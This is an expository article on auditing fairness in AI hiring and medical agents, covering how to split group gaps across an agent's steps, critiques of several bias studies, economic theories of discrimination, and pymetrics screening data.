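A matched-pair audit can show that an agent treats two groups differently, but the remedy depends on which step causes the difference. If the payroll agent checks men's certificates against a register more often than women's, the employer has to change how the agent chooses its tools. If it checks everyone's but the register omits many foreign colleges, retraining the model won't help. More steps don't necessarily lead to more unfairness. Morla and colleagues found no sign in AgentFairBench that gaps widened as they gave models more to do, though no tools ran in those tests.

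### Splitting a gap between two steps

In the simplest case, the agent has one good tool and a fallback. For example, the payroll agent can send an applicant's work sample to a skills classifier or judge from the résumé alone. A correct decision advances a good clerk or rejects a poor one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the agent sends to the classifier | 80% | 50% |
| Correct decisions with the classifier | 90% | 80% |
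| Correct decisions without it | 60% | 60% |
| Correct decisions overall | 84% | 70% |

The bottom row follows from the others. For group A it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, and for group B it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70.

To divide the 14 points between the two steps, the assessor starts from group B's figures and replaces them with group A's one at a time. Raising the classifier's accuracy for group B to 90 percent lifts the total from 70 to 75, and then sending 80 percent of the group to the classifier lifts it to 84. In this order, tool accuracy accounts for 5 points and routing for 9. If the assessor changes the routing first, the total rises to 76, so routing accounts for 6 points and accuracy for the other 8.

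Let q be the share of group A's cases that reach the tool, a the tool's accuracy for group A, q′ and a′ the same figures for group B, and f the accuracy of the fallback. The two versions are

gap = (q − q′)(a − f) + q′(a − a′) = 9 + 5

gap = (q − q′)(a′ − f) + q(a − a′) = 6 + 8

Social scientists call this the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a version in 1955 for comparing rates in two populations. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately used the same idea to estimate how much of a pay gap comes from differences in education and experience, and how much from differences in what employers pay for them.

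### Which order to report

The two versions disagree about 3 points, which neither step produces alone. Better routing brings another 30 percent of group B's cases to the classifier, and accuracy on those cases rises by a further 10 points if the classifier has improved too. The combined effect is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 points. An assessor can report it separately, with 6 points for routing, 5 for accuracy and 3 for the combination. The assessor can also average over the possible orders, which gives 7.5 for routing and 6.5 for accuracy, but with five steps there are 120 orders to average.

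An employer usually wants to know what a particular change would achieve, which an average over the two orders doesn't show, even though it avoids an arbitrary choice. If the employer can change only the routing this month, group B gains 6 points. If the vendor has already promised a better classifier, changing the routing after that improvement gains 9. The assessor should therefore use the order in which the changes will happen, and report the other order as well. Otherwise the classifier's vendor can truthfully say that its product accounts for 5 of the 14 points, when fixing it last would recover 8.

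The estimate for a single step can also be less certain than the estimate of the overall gap. With 200 applicants in each group, the 14-point overall gap has a margin of error of about 8 points. Only 160 people from group A and 100 from group B reached the classifier, so the 10-point difference in its accuracy has a margin of about 9 points. The 30-point difference in routing is too large to attribute to chance. With this much data, an assessor could tell the employer that the agent routes the groups differently, but would have only weak evidence that the classifier is less accurate for group B.

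### When different cases reach the tool

The arithmetic assumes that group B's cases would do as well as the table suggests if the agent routed them differently. This may be wrong, because the agent might send group B's applicants to the classifier only when their résumés are confusing. The classifier would then look inaccurate for group B because it gets the hard cases. Economists have the same problem with pay data, and they can't rerun the labour market to resolve it.

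The easiest check is to run the classifier on every applicant's work sample, including those the agent never sent to it. This measures the classifier's accuracy on the same range of cases for both groups. An assessor can also rerun the agent, forcing it to call the classifier for every applicant, and see how much of the overall gap remains.

Matched applications allow a more exact test. The assessor runs the version with a man's name and saves every tool result, then runs the version with a woman's name, supplying the saved results in the same order instead of letting the agent choose its own calls. Suppose the agent normally advances the man's version two percentage points more often, and this substitution reduces the difference to half a point. Most of the gap then came from which tools the agent called or the inputs it gave them, and the rest from how it judged identical evidence. The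 assessor should also run the test in the other direction, supplying the woman's results to the man's version, because the order problem applies here too. The test has a weakness, since a model may treat results it didn't request differently from those it did.

### An audit of chest X-ray agents

The most detailed attempt to trace unfairness through an agent's steps is *DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026), which studied MedRAX, an open-source agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. A language model, which the paper calls the driver, reads the question, chooses among six kinds of tool, and then writes an answer. The tools include a classifier that names likely diseases, a segmentation tool that outlines parts of the image, and a report generator.

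They tried five drivers: Google's Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models of about 8 billion parameters each. One dataset had 2,500 questions drawn from 675 clinical cases. They built the other, with 2,000 questions, from 400 X-ray studies balanced by sex and age. A language model wrote those questions and people checked the answers. Xu and colleagues compared men with women, and patients under 60 with older ones, at three points:

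- Tool exposure bias is the difference in accuracy between two groups, counting only the cases in which the agent used a given tool at least once.
- Tool transition bias is the difference in routing. For each pair of tools, it compares how often the agent follows the first with the second in each group.
- Reasoning bias covers three features of the final response: a quality score from another language model, the number of hedging words such as "possibly", and the number of words such as "elderly" or "female".

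One of the models driving the agent, Alibaba's Qwen3VL, had an equalized-odds gap of 20.79 percent between younger and older patients. In cases where the agent had used a segmentation tool, accuracy differed between groups by up to 50 percent.

The first figure is hard to interpret. On the same questions, Qwen3VL's accuracy for the two age groups differed by only 2.10 percentage points. Equalized odds compares people with the same true answer, but Xu and colleagues define the true answer as the position of the correct option among six, which has no medical meaning. Dividing the questions by position also leaves few in each comparison. If the measure takes the largest of six differences, and the groups are equal in size and accuracy, chance alone would produce a gap of about 8 points on average, close to the lower end of the reported interval (8.91 to 33.72).

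The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy for younger and older patients differed by 1.89 to 3.55 points for Qwen3VL, Gemini and two of the other drivers, across both datasets. If 2,500 questions were split evenly between the two groups and true accuracy were 67 percent for both, chance alone would produce an average difference of 1.5 points, and a difference above 3.7 points about one time in twenty. Several questions concern the same patient, which makes chance differences larger.

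The confidence intervals for these gaps all exclude zero, but they would do so even if the agent were perfectly fair. Xu and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times and recorded the size of the gap each time without its direction. A resample in which men did 2 points better counts the same as one in which women did, and an absolute value is almost never exactly zero. The interval around Qwen3VL's 2.10-point gap starts at 0.06. For Gemini's use of demographic words about men and women, the reported gap of 0.01 lies outside its own interval, which runs from 0.06 to 4.22. Always subtracting the two groups' figures in the same order would give intervals that can include zero and would show which group did worse.

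The 50 percent figure is the most extreme value across the drivers and probably reflects small samples. Gaps for the disease classifier stayed near zero on the same dataset, and a different tool, the visualizer, had the largest gaps on the second dataset. If an agent calls a tool for only four women and four men, and answers correctly for two of the women and all of the men, the gap is 50 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 10-point gap when accuracy is around 60 percent, an assessor needs about 380 uses of the tool in each group. If the agent calls the tool in one case in twenty, the assessor needs about 7,600 cases per group.

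Even if a 50-point gap is real, the segmentation tool may not have caused it. Diseases differ by age and sex, so the agent may call the tool on harder questions for one group. An assessor can test the driver by keeping the X-ray the same and changing the sex or age stated in the accompanying text. The patient's sex can't be changed in the X-ray without altering the image, but the assessor can score the segmentation tool directly against outlines drawn by radiologists.

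In the routing results for the second dataset, the agent called the classifier again after the visualizer more often for men than for women, which Xu and colleagues say needs further investigation. The extra calls could reflect more care or more confusion, and comparing how often one tool follows another doesn't show which. This comparison also leaves out the tools' results. A hiring agent could double-check women only when the first result was favourable, and men only when it was unfavourable, and still have identical transition rates for both.

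A few of the differences in the final responses are too large to dismiss. Another model's quality ratings of Gemini's answers on the second dataset differed by 0.21 points between men and women (interval 0.10 to 0.33). Other differences are very uncertain. Qwen3VL's answers for older and younger patients differed by nearly 12 hedging words on average, but the interval runs from 0.9 to 39, which suggests that a few extremely long answers account for much of the difference.

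The three measures in what Xu and colleagues call a decomposition don't add up to the overall gap. One is in points of accuracy, another in rates of moving between tools, and the third in words and quality scores. To connect a tool's gap to the total, the assessor also needs to know how often the agent used the tool for each group and how well it did in the other cases. If the agent used the segmentation tool in 1 percent of cases, equally for both groups, a 50-point gap in those cases would add half a point to the total. The method is still useful for deciding where to look. Once the routing matrix or the tool comparison points to a step, the assessor can rerun the agent with that step held constant to see how much it matters.

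### Identities assigned to the agent

A group signal can enter before the agent calls any tool, through the instructions that assign its role. A developer might describe a personal agent as a farmer's assistant, or have it speak as a member of the community it serves. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) told three models to take on 23 identities, such as "Asian", "Muslim" or "Laborer", and then gave them unrelated tasks: housework in a simulated home, online shopping, a card game, operating a computer by typed commands, and querying a database.

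The largest losses were all in the card game. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell by 19.1 points, from 78.2 with no assigned identity to 59.1 as someone from America. DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 26.2 points, from 71.2 with no assigned identity to 45.0 as someone from Africa. The changes on most other tasks were much smaller, and some were improvements. DeepSeek did better at housework under five of the six racial and geographic identities and the same under the sixth, and its shopping scores changed by less than two points.

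The comparison with no identity exaggerates the effect of race or origin. The baseline lacked both the identity and the opening exchange that assigned it, so performance could have fallen because of the exchange itself, whatever identity it assigned. GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 both played cards worse than the baseline under all six racial and geographic identities. A neutral role, such as "you are a person", would have been a better baseline.

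Comparing the identities with one another avoids this problem, and large differences remain. DeepSeek scored 77.0 as a white player and 45.0 as a player from Africa. But Qwen3 got its lowest score, 37.9, as a white player, and GPT-4o-mini did better as a Black player than as any of the other five identities. The order of the identities differs between models, which is evidence against a shared stereotype about who is good at cards. Card games also involve chance, so each identity needs repeated runs to establish a stable score.

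Cao and colleagues see stereotypes in the housework results, where GPT-4o-mini did worse when assigned a male identity than a female one. The evidence is thin. All the housework scores are even numbers, which suggests there were 50 tasks. If so, the male version completed 23 and the female version 28. Because the evidence is thin and the models are from 2024 and 2025, the study doesn't show that assigning a particular identity will make a current agent worse. It is still a good reason to vary the role description in audits, especially for agents that plan over many steps.

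### Several models deciding together

Some systems divide a decision among several models that discuss the case until they agree. Testing each model separately may then miss a bias, or find one that the discussion removes. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, using two standard datasets. The tasks were to predict which of a German bank's loan customers were high credit risks and which people in US census records earned over $50,000 a year. The study used 20 teams of three models each, whose members argued for up to five rounds.

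The paper's clearest example of a team with a larger gap than any of its members comes from the income data. Working alone, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo had accuracy gaps between men and women of 10.9, 10.8 and 11.5 percentage points. Working together, they had a gap of 13.3 or 13.6 points, depending on how the discussion worked. Another team's gap was 9.2 or 7.7 points, smaller than any member's, which ranged from 9.5 to 10.9.

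These changes are small. The test used 488 people, and about a third of those in the full dataset are women, so a rise of 1.8 points over the most biased member amounts to different answers for roughly three women or six men. An accuracy gap is also a doubtful measure of bias for this task. In the full dataset, about 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women earn over $50,000, so a program that answered "no" for everybody would be right about 69 percent of men and 89 percent of women. Much of an 11-point gap could arise because women's incomes are easier to predict.

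Across all the teams, discussion usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly, with a median relative reduction of 3 percent on the income data and 8 percent on the credit data. At the 95th percentile, the gap grew by 38 and 45 percent, respectively. Madigan and colleagues report that teams amplified bias by up to ten times in extreme cases, but such ratios depend heavily on the size of the starting gap. xAI's Grok 4, working alone on the income data, had a gap of only 2.3 points in precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were correct. A team with a gap of 23 points would have ten times Grok's gap, but only about one and a half times the gap of a member whose own gap was 15 points.

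Madigan and colleagues conclude that the bias belongs to the group and can't be traced to its members. For an employer or a bank the practical advice is right, since only a test of the whole system shows what it does. But a team's gap can differ from its members' gaps without any discussion. If three models each have probability p of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

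p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Suppose three models vote, their errors are independent, and each is right for 75 percent of one group and 65 percent of the other. The majority is right for 84.4 and 71.8 percent, so voting widens the gap from 10 points to 12.6. If each model is right for 95 and 85 percent instead, voting narrows the gap to 5.4 points. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so this calculation won't predict a particular team's results. If they make the same mistakes more often for one group, voting will help that group less.

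An assessor can separate the effect of combining the models' answers from the effect of their discussion if the system records each model's answer before it sees the others'. The majority of those first answers shows how combining the models changes the gap, and any further change comes from the discussion. In one of the two formats that Madigan and colleagues used, the models write independent drafts first, so the necessary data exist.

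Discussion among models can create a preference that none of them started with. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) examines models that have to agree on a shared convention, such as a word. Coordination could amplify the models' biases, create new ones or overturn existing ones, and the effect changed with the number of models. The experiments didn't test decisions such as who gets a loan, but they are a reason to repeat an audit when a vendor changes the number of models in a team.

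### Writing a résumé and screening it

The tool chain can begin before the employer's agent receives a résumé, because many applicants now have a language model write theirs. If women advance less often, the writing model may have described them less impressively, or the screening model may have scored them lower than men with the same description.

*The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) examined both stages in an earlier OpenAI model. It found that when the model wrote résumés for invented candidates, it gave women jobs with less experience and gave Asian and Hispanic candidates signs of being immigrants, such as foreign education. A much larger study, *Automating inequality?*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations,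 or 60 for each combination of model and occupation if they were evenly divided. The researchers randomly assigned a gender in the prompts, and their design separated the effect of the wording from that of the later assessment.

The logic of such a design is to vary gender twice. One model writes a résumé for a man and another for a woman. The screening model then scores each text once labelled as a man's and once as a woman's. With invented scores, the results might be:

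| | Screened as a man's | Screened as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a man | 75 | 74 |
| Written for a woman | 73 | 71 |

A man who uses both services scores 75 and a woman scores 71. Changing the text first attributes 2 points of the gap to writing and 2 to screening, while changing the label first attributes 3 to writing and 1 to screening. The split again depends on the order because changing the label lowers the score of the text written for a woman by 2 points and that of the text written for a man by only 1.

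Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, preregistered the study and included a third condition that withheld the applicant's gender from the model. This condition can show whether the model writes unusually well for men, unusually badly for women, or both.

The writing stage did leave traces of gender in the résumés. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender of 81 percent of them. A screening model could detect the same clues, as models did with Tan and colleagues' nameless résumés.

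In the screening stage, the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but this average combined a disadvantage for women in some male-dominated occupations with an advantage in some female-dominated ones. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School notes in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that scores differed by about 2.7 percent in the most segregated occupations. In occupations where women held fewer than 10 percent of the jobs, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first filter. The models also recommended pay that differed by 1.6 percent on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000.

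Carrasco Farré argues that audits should examine each occupation, since a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular job. An agent's steps should be examined separately for the same reason. If routing raises group B's results by 5 points and a poor classifier lowers them by 5, the overall gap is zero until somebody replaces the classifier or changes the routing. Splitting the results by occupation leaves less data for each one, however. Sixty résumés per model and occupation are too few to show whether one model is biased about one job, so the pattern across many occupations is more reliable than the result for any one of them.

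The results are narrow in scope. The résumés were in English and set in the US labour market, and no real applicant won or lost a job. The pattern varied with the model and with whether the researchers stated the gender or signalled it by name. Giving the writing model more detail about education and experience reduced some of the differences in its text, which makes sense because a model given an applicant's history has less to invent. The differences are probably largest when an applicant provides only a job title and a name and asks for a finished résumé.

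Instructions were a poor way to correct the screening. Asking the models to be neutral left most of the bias in place, and asking them to favour women changed scores by more than 20 percent, several times the original gap.

### What the agent has to record

Nobody can trace a gap through an agent that stores only its final decisions. Xu and colleagues could compare tools because MedRAX keeps a complete record of each call, its result and the final response. A hiring or lending agent needs somewhat more than that, because an assessor will want to rerun it:

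- the exact input, including any role description and the version of the model
- the list of tools the agent could have used, as well as those it did use
- the arguments of each call, since an agent may search under a full name for one applicant and a surname for another
- the unedited result of each call, with errors and timeouts marked as such
- the score before any cutoff, and the cutoff itself
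- in a system of several models, each model's first answer and every later revision

The second item helps distinguish an agent that chose not to check a woman's certificate from one that couldn't because the register was offline, two causes that are often confused. The fourth separates "No record found" from "the search timed out". Both may lead the agent to the same rejection, but the first points to gaps in the register and the second to a connection fault. Either problem could affect one group more than another, for example if lookups of foreign qualifications take longer and so time out more often.

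Saved tool results also make reruns more reliable. Registers change, and vendors may update classifiers without notice, so an assessor who calls the live tools a month later may be testing a different system. With the original results, the assessor can replay a case and change one step at a time.

The record should include the model's written reasoning, but the assessor shouldn't rely on it to decide which step caused the gap, because *Biases in the Blind Spot* found omissions in such reasoning. If the agent writes that it skipped the certificate check because the college was well known, the assessor can test that by rerunning the case with the same college and a different name.

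Information about applicants' groups belongs in a separate file, linked by a code, so that the agent and the recruiters can't see it while they decide. If applicants decline to supply it, the employer can still run matched applications, which can show that the agent routes people differently because of a name. But these tests can't show how often real applicants from each group reached the better tool, which the assessor needs to know to work out how much of a real gap comes from routing.

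## Reading real outcomes with the methods of economics

Six months after the payroll agent goes live, the employer has a log of its real decisions. The agent advanced 30 percent of men and 22.5 percent of women. These applicants are not matched, so the men may have had more experience or applied for jobs that were easier to get. Economists have had the same problem with pay and hiring records since the 1950s. They sort the possible causes of a gap by what drives the decision, which helps because a remedy for one cause can fail to fix another.

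### Prejudice and competition

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker modelled employers who dislike hiring members of some group and act as if each of those workers cost them extra. Such an employer might value a woman's work at £28,000 a year when it is worth £30,000. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. An AI agent can follow the same rule without disliking anyone. If raters marked down praise of women for reasons unrelated to the job, an agent trained on their ratings may subtract a few points from any application with a woman's name, however strong it is.

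*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) describes the main theoretical objection to prejudice as an explanation of discrimination, made by Kenneth Arrow. Prejudice costs employers money, so those who pass over good workers should eventually lose out to rivals who hire them. In later models, prejudice can still lower a group's pay because looking for a job takes time. If some employers refuse to hire a group, its members can expect fewer offers and will settle for less, so even unprejudiced employers can pay them less.

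Both points apply to agents. An employer with a biased agent faces little competitive pressure if its rivals bought the same agent. And an agent that negotiates salaries could offer members of a group less just by accurately estimating what they will accept.

### Group membership as evidence

Statistical discrimination needs no prejudice. An employer who can't observe ability directly may use group membership as a clue to it. In Edmund Phelps's 1972 model, the employer sees a test score that measures ability with some error, and estimates

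expected ability = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of the test's error)

The less reliable the test, the more the estimate depends on the group average. Two applicants with the same score can therefore get different estimates if their groups have different averages or if the test is less reliable for one group.

Suppose ability averages 60 among both men and women, with a standard deviation of 10. The test's error has a standard deviation of 5 for men and 10 for women, perhaps because the skills classifier learned mostly from men's work. Then w is 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women. If a man and a woman both score 80, his estimate is 76 and hers is 70. If they both score 40, the order reverses, and his estimate is 44 and hers is 50.

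These differences cancel out on average, so both groups have a mean estimate of 60, but they don't cancel if the agent applies a cutoff. If ability and error follow a bell curve, 13.2 percent of men and 7.9 percent of women get estimates above 70, so the selection-rate ratio is 0.6 even though the groups are equally able. With a cutoff of 50, women would be selected slightly more often than men. A test that is less reliable for a group therefore hurts that group when the employer is selective and helps it when the employer rejects only the weakest applicants.

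Arrow pointed out that an employer's low expectations can be self-fulfilling. Onuchic explains this with a model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, in which workers decide whether to pay for training and the employer sees only an imperfect sign of whether they did. Suppose a better job is worth £5,000 to an applicant. If the agent trusts certificates from one neighbourhood, training might raise an applicant's chance of the job from 30 to 70 percent, a gain worth £2,000. If it discounts certificates from another neighbourhood, training might raise the chance only from 20 to 30 percent, a gain worth £500. Fewer people there will train, and the agent's low estimate of them will become accurate, even if people in the two neighbourhoods started out equally able.

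Beliefs about groups can also be wrong. Employers may exaggerate a real difference because it fits a stereotype, or rely on earlier evaluations without allowing for the evaluators' prejudice. Language models can make both errors because they learn about groups from what people have written, some of it decades old. An agent that predicts that women will leave a job within two years may be relying on a pattern that no longer holds.

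### Gaps that earlier decisions create

An agent can also apply one sensible rule to everybody and still pass on discrimination by other people. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, separate these effects:

total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

Direct discrimination is the effect of group membership on a decision when everything else in a person's file stays the same. Systemic discrimination is the effect of differences in the file that come from discrimination elsewhere. Bohren and colleagues point out, for example, that biased policing can give equally qualified Black and white applicants different criminal records. An employer who counts a record against everyone equally will then reject more of the Black applicants.

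*Treatment effects without multicollinearity* (2024) applies this split to earnings data. It estimates total discrimination against Black workers at $3,740 a year, of which $2,230 is direct, leaving about $1,510 as systemic. The split depends on which background facts the data include, because any earlier disadvantage missing from the data can be counted as direct discrimination.

A matched-pair audit measures only direct discrimination. To measure the rest, Bohren and colleagues designed the iterated audit, which follows the effects of one decision into the next. The arithmetic is easy to see in an invented case. If 50 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of equally able Black applicants get a first job, and a second employer then advances 40 percent of people with experience and 10 percent of people without, whatever their race, the results are

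white applicants: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 percent

Black applicants: 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 percent

An audit that changed only the names would find no discrimination by the second employer, even though equally able people have different chances there. In a field experiment, Bohren and colleagues found that racial discrimination built up over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, and then gave experience a lot of weight. A second experiment traced systemic discrimination in science and engineering jobs to gender differences in the wording of recommendation letters. An agent that reads references could discriminate in the same way.

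### What data would tell the causes apart

Economists usually must infer the cause of a gap from records alone. With an agent, an assessor can also rerun cases, change the name, or supply better information and see how the decision changes. The last column of the table covers people who only just passed, after the employer has seen them work.

| Cause of the gap | Changing only the name | Adding reliable evidence of skill | Results of people who only just passed |
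|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | Changes decisions | Gap remains | Disfavoured group does better |
| Accurate statistical discrimination | Changes decisions | Gap shrinks | About the same |
| Mistaken beliefs | Changes decisions | Gap shrinks | Disfavoured group does better |
| Earlier discrimination | No effect | Gap shrinks if the earlier decisions only made skill harder to see | Disfavoured group does better if its skill is harder to see |

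The last row is conditional because earlier discrimination can work in two ways, according to Bohren and colleagues. It can make people look less skilled than they are, as with biased policing, or it can deny them the chance to learn. A work-sample test would help someone with an unfair criminal record but not someone no employer had ever trained.

The assessor can separate prejudice from mistaken beliefs by putting the true figures in the prompt, such as figures showing that men and women stay in the job equally long. If the gap closes, a wrong belief probably caused it. If it doesn't, the agent may have the equivalent of prejudice, or it may not have used the figures. An agent can also have several of these faults at once.

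### The outcome test

The table's last column is the basis of the outcome test, which also goes back to Becker. If an employer sets a higher bar for women, the women it hires should perform better than the men. The test is attractive because it only requires comparing how the hires turned out, without matched cases or a list of everything the decision-maker knew.

But employers usually compare the average results of everyone they hired, while the theory is about the people who only just got in. Suppose the agent advances anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of becoming a good clerk, whatever their group. Half of the people it advances from group A have a 90 percent chance and half have a 55 percent chance. Everyone it advances from group B has a 60 percent chance. If they are all hired, 72.5 percent of A's hires and 60 percent of B's turn out well. The agent used the same cutoff for both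 groups, but the averages make it look as if B's was lower, because group A included some applicants who were far above the cutoff.

The same error can hide real discrimination. If the agent required a 60 percent chance from B and only 50 percent from A, the figures in this example would not change, because everyone from B already has a 60 percent chance. The employer would conclude that the agent favoured B, even though it held B to a higher standard.

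If a hiring agent logs its scores, an assessor can identify the people who only just passed, which is rarely possible with records of human decisions. If the cutoff is 70, for example, the assessor can compare the men and women who scored between 70 and 72. If 65 percent of these women and 50 percent of these men do well in the job, the scores probably understate women's ability relative to men's. Few people fall in such a narrow band, though, and even with 200 hires from each group, the difference in success rates has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

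Even a well-run outcome test can't detect accurate statistical discrimination. In the example with the unreliable skills test, a woman needs a score of 80 to reach an estimate of 70, while a man needs only 72.5. But men and women at the cutoff are equally able on average, so their results will match. An employer who objects to using sex as evidence needs a matched-pair audit to detect it.

The test also doesn't cover applicants the agent rejected, because nobody observes their performance. One remedy is to advance a few applicants at random from just below the cutoff. If the women among them do much better than the men, the agent is turning away good women. The employer has to hold some extra interviews to do this, and it still has to measure performance in a way that doesn't depend on prejudiced managers.

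### How pooling hides a gap

Before looking for causes, the assessor has to measure the gap correctly, and adding up decisions about different jobs can reverse it. The agent in this example screens for two jobs:

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 400 (10%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | 0.60 |
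| Both jobs | 90 of 500 (18%) | 126 of 500 (25.2%) | 1.40 |

Group B does much worse in each job but better overall, because most of its members applied for job 1, which is easier to get. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The four-fifths rule, a US screening convention, treats a selection-rate ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Group A's overall ratio is 0.71, so the pooled figures would raise a concern about group A.

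Separate figures for each job avoid this error but leave fewer people in each comparison. To avoid the error while using all 1,000 applications, the assessor can calculate what share of each group would advance if both groups applied for the jobs in the same proportions. If half of each group applied for each job, 30 percent of A and 18 percent of B would advance, and the ratio would again be 0.60.

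If the agent also advises people which job to apply for, and steers group B towards the lower-paid one, job-by-job figures leave out part of the unfairness. The assessor should then start from everyone who approached the employer and compare the jobs they ended up with.

### The pymetrics records

The best evidence that pooling matters in practice comes from pymetrics, whose game-based system is not a language-model agent. Applicants play up to 16 games meant to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks, and a separate statistical model for each client scores the results. pymetrics trains this model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and in an average position 58.2 percent of applicants do.

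Bommasani and colleagues obtained data on 3.4 million applicants for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The recommendations look fairly even when pooled. The system recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and white applicants, is 0.90. The company's researchers had earlier reported that pooled figures raised no concern.

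Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They flagged a position if a group's ratio failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the hundreds of positions tested. They flagged 82 of 772 positions for Black applicants and 47 of 883 for Asian applicants. Those positions were popular, receiving 25.87 percent of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74 percent of those from Asian applicants. Even grouping positions by type of occupation hid nearly all the problem. The combined ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where the researchers could test about ten positions.

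Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern. Comparing every group with the group that did best in a position exaggerates gaps somewhat, but it should do so for all groups. Bommasani and colleagues flagged only 4 of 877 positions for white applicants and 6 of 748 for Hispanic applicants.

If the system had recommended applicants from every group for the flagged positions at the rate of the most selected group, 29,320 more applications from Asian applicants and 11,513 more from Black applicants would have advanced. The Asian figure is larger because Asian applicants sent far more applications. As a share of each group's applications to the flagged positions, the shortfall was about 25 percent for Asian applicants and 29 percent for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so these figures are not counts of wrongly rejected people,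 and nobody can run an outcome test on the data.

The records don't show why the gaps arose. Direct discrimination is unlikely, because the games contain no names and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Clients' past hiring decisions are a plausible cause, because a model trained on a client's current employees will favour applicants who play the games as those employees do.

*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary the researchers wrote for Stanford's AI institute (HAI), goes further and states that such tools increase racial bias. The study can't establish that because it has no data on how the same employers would have screened these applicants without the tool.

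### Rejection by every employer

The pymetrics data contain more blanket rejections than independent decisions would produce, even among people who sent only a few applications. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If each rejection were independent and occurred at the average rate of 41.8 percent, roughly 3 percent would have got none. The 4 percent figure for ten applications comes from only 522 applicants, about 21 of whom were rejected all ten times.

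In a few cases, the reason is that an applicant rejected by one company got the same score from the next, because 42 of the models served more than one company. More often, the models differed but used the same games, which applicants could play only once every 330 days.

Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants on 495 models, with usable results for 939 people. Each person passed at least 52 of the models, but people don't apply everywhere. Among the kinds of positions each person might realistically try, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of failing all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

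It is less clear how much of this is unfair. Two good recruiters who never met would also tend to reject the same weak applicants, so more agreement than chance is not evidence of error. The comparison with 83,000 fictitious applications, where rejections matched independent decisions, doesn't resolve this. The researchers had made those résumés about equally appealing, so employers had little difference in quality to agree about. Real applicants differ in quality, so their rejections would probably cluster under human recruiters too.

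*Monocultural Biases* (2026) suggests that language models could have similar effects. It gave models from ten providers multiple-choice hiring questions and found that training after the base model stage made them better at selecting applicants for their skills and experience, but also 3.6 percent less likely to hire older workers. Because this shift was uniform across models, rates of systemic exclusion became more unequal, ranging from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across demographic groups. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reading real applications as an agent would. But the result suggests that an employer who switches providers to escape a bias may find the same bias in the new model.

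### Stereotypes that an agent learns from feedback

These biases all exist before the agent makes its first decision, but an agent that remembers how its past choices turned out can also develop new ones. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested this with a game that psychologists had used with people. The model advises the mayor of a fictional city and fills 40 vacancies one at a time. For each vacancy, it chooses among four applicants from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and immediately learns whether the person it chose succeeded. The jobs fall into four classes, with examples such as doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at any job, but the model isn't told this.

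Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each group ended up in particular classes of job:

stratification = 2 − average over groups of H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of a group's jobs that fall in each class. A group spread evenly over the four classes has an H of 2, and a group confined to one class has an H of 0. The index therefore runs from 0, for an even spread, to 2, for complete segregation. Random assignment gives an index of 0.25 instead of 0, because a group that gets about ten jobs will have an uneven mix by chance.

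People scored 0.84 in this game, the most advanced models tested averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than older ones did, although they usually do better on standard bias tests. In most cases, a model gave the good jobs to different groups in different runs, so it was learning the pattern during the game, not from its training text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it answered without reasoning first, its assignments varied much less from run to run, which suggests that the names or the order of the groups had some influence.

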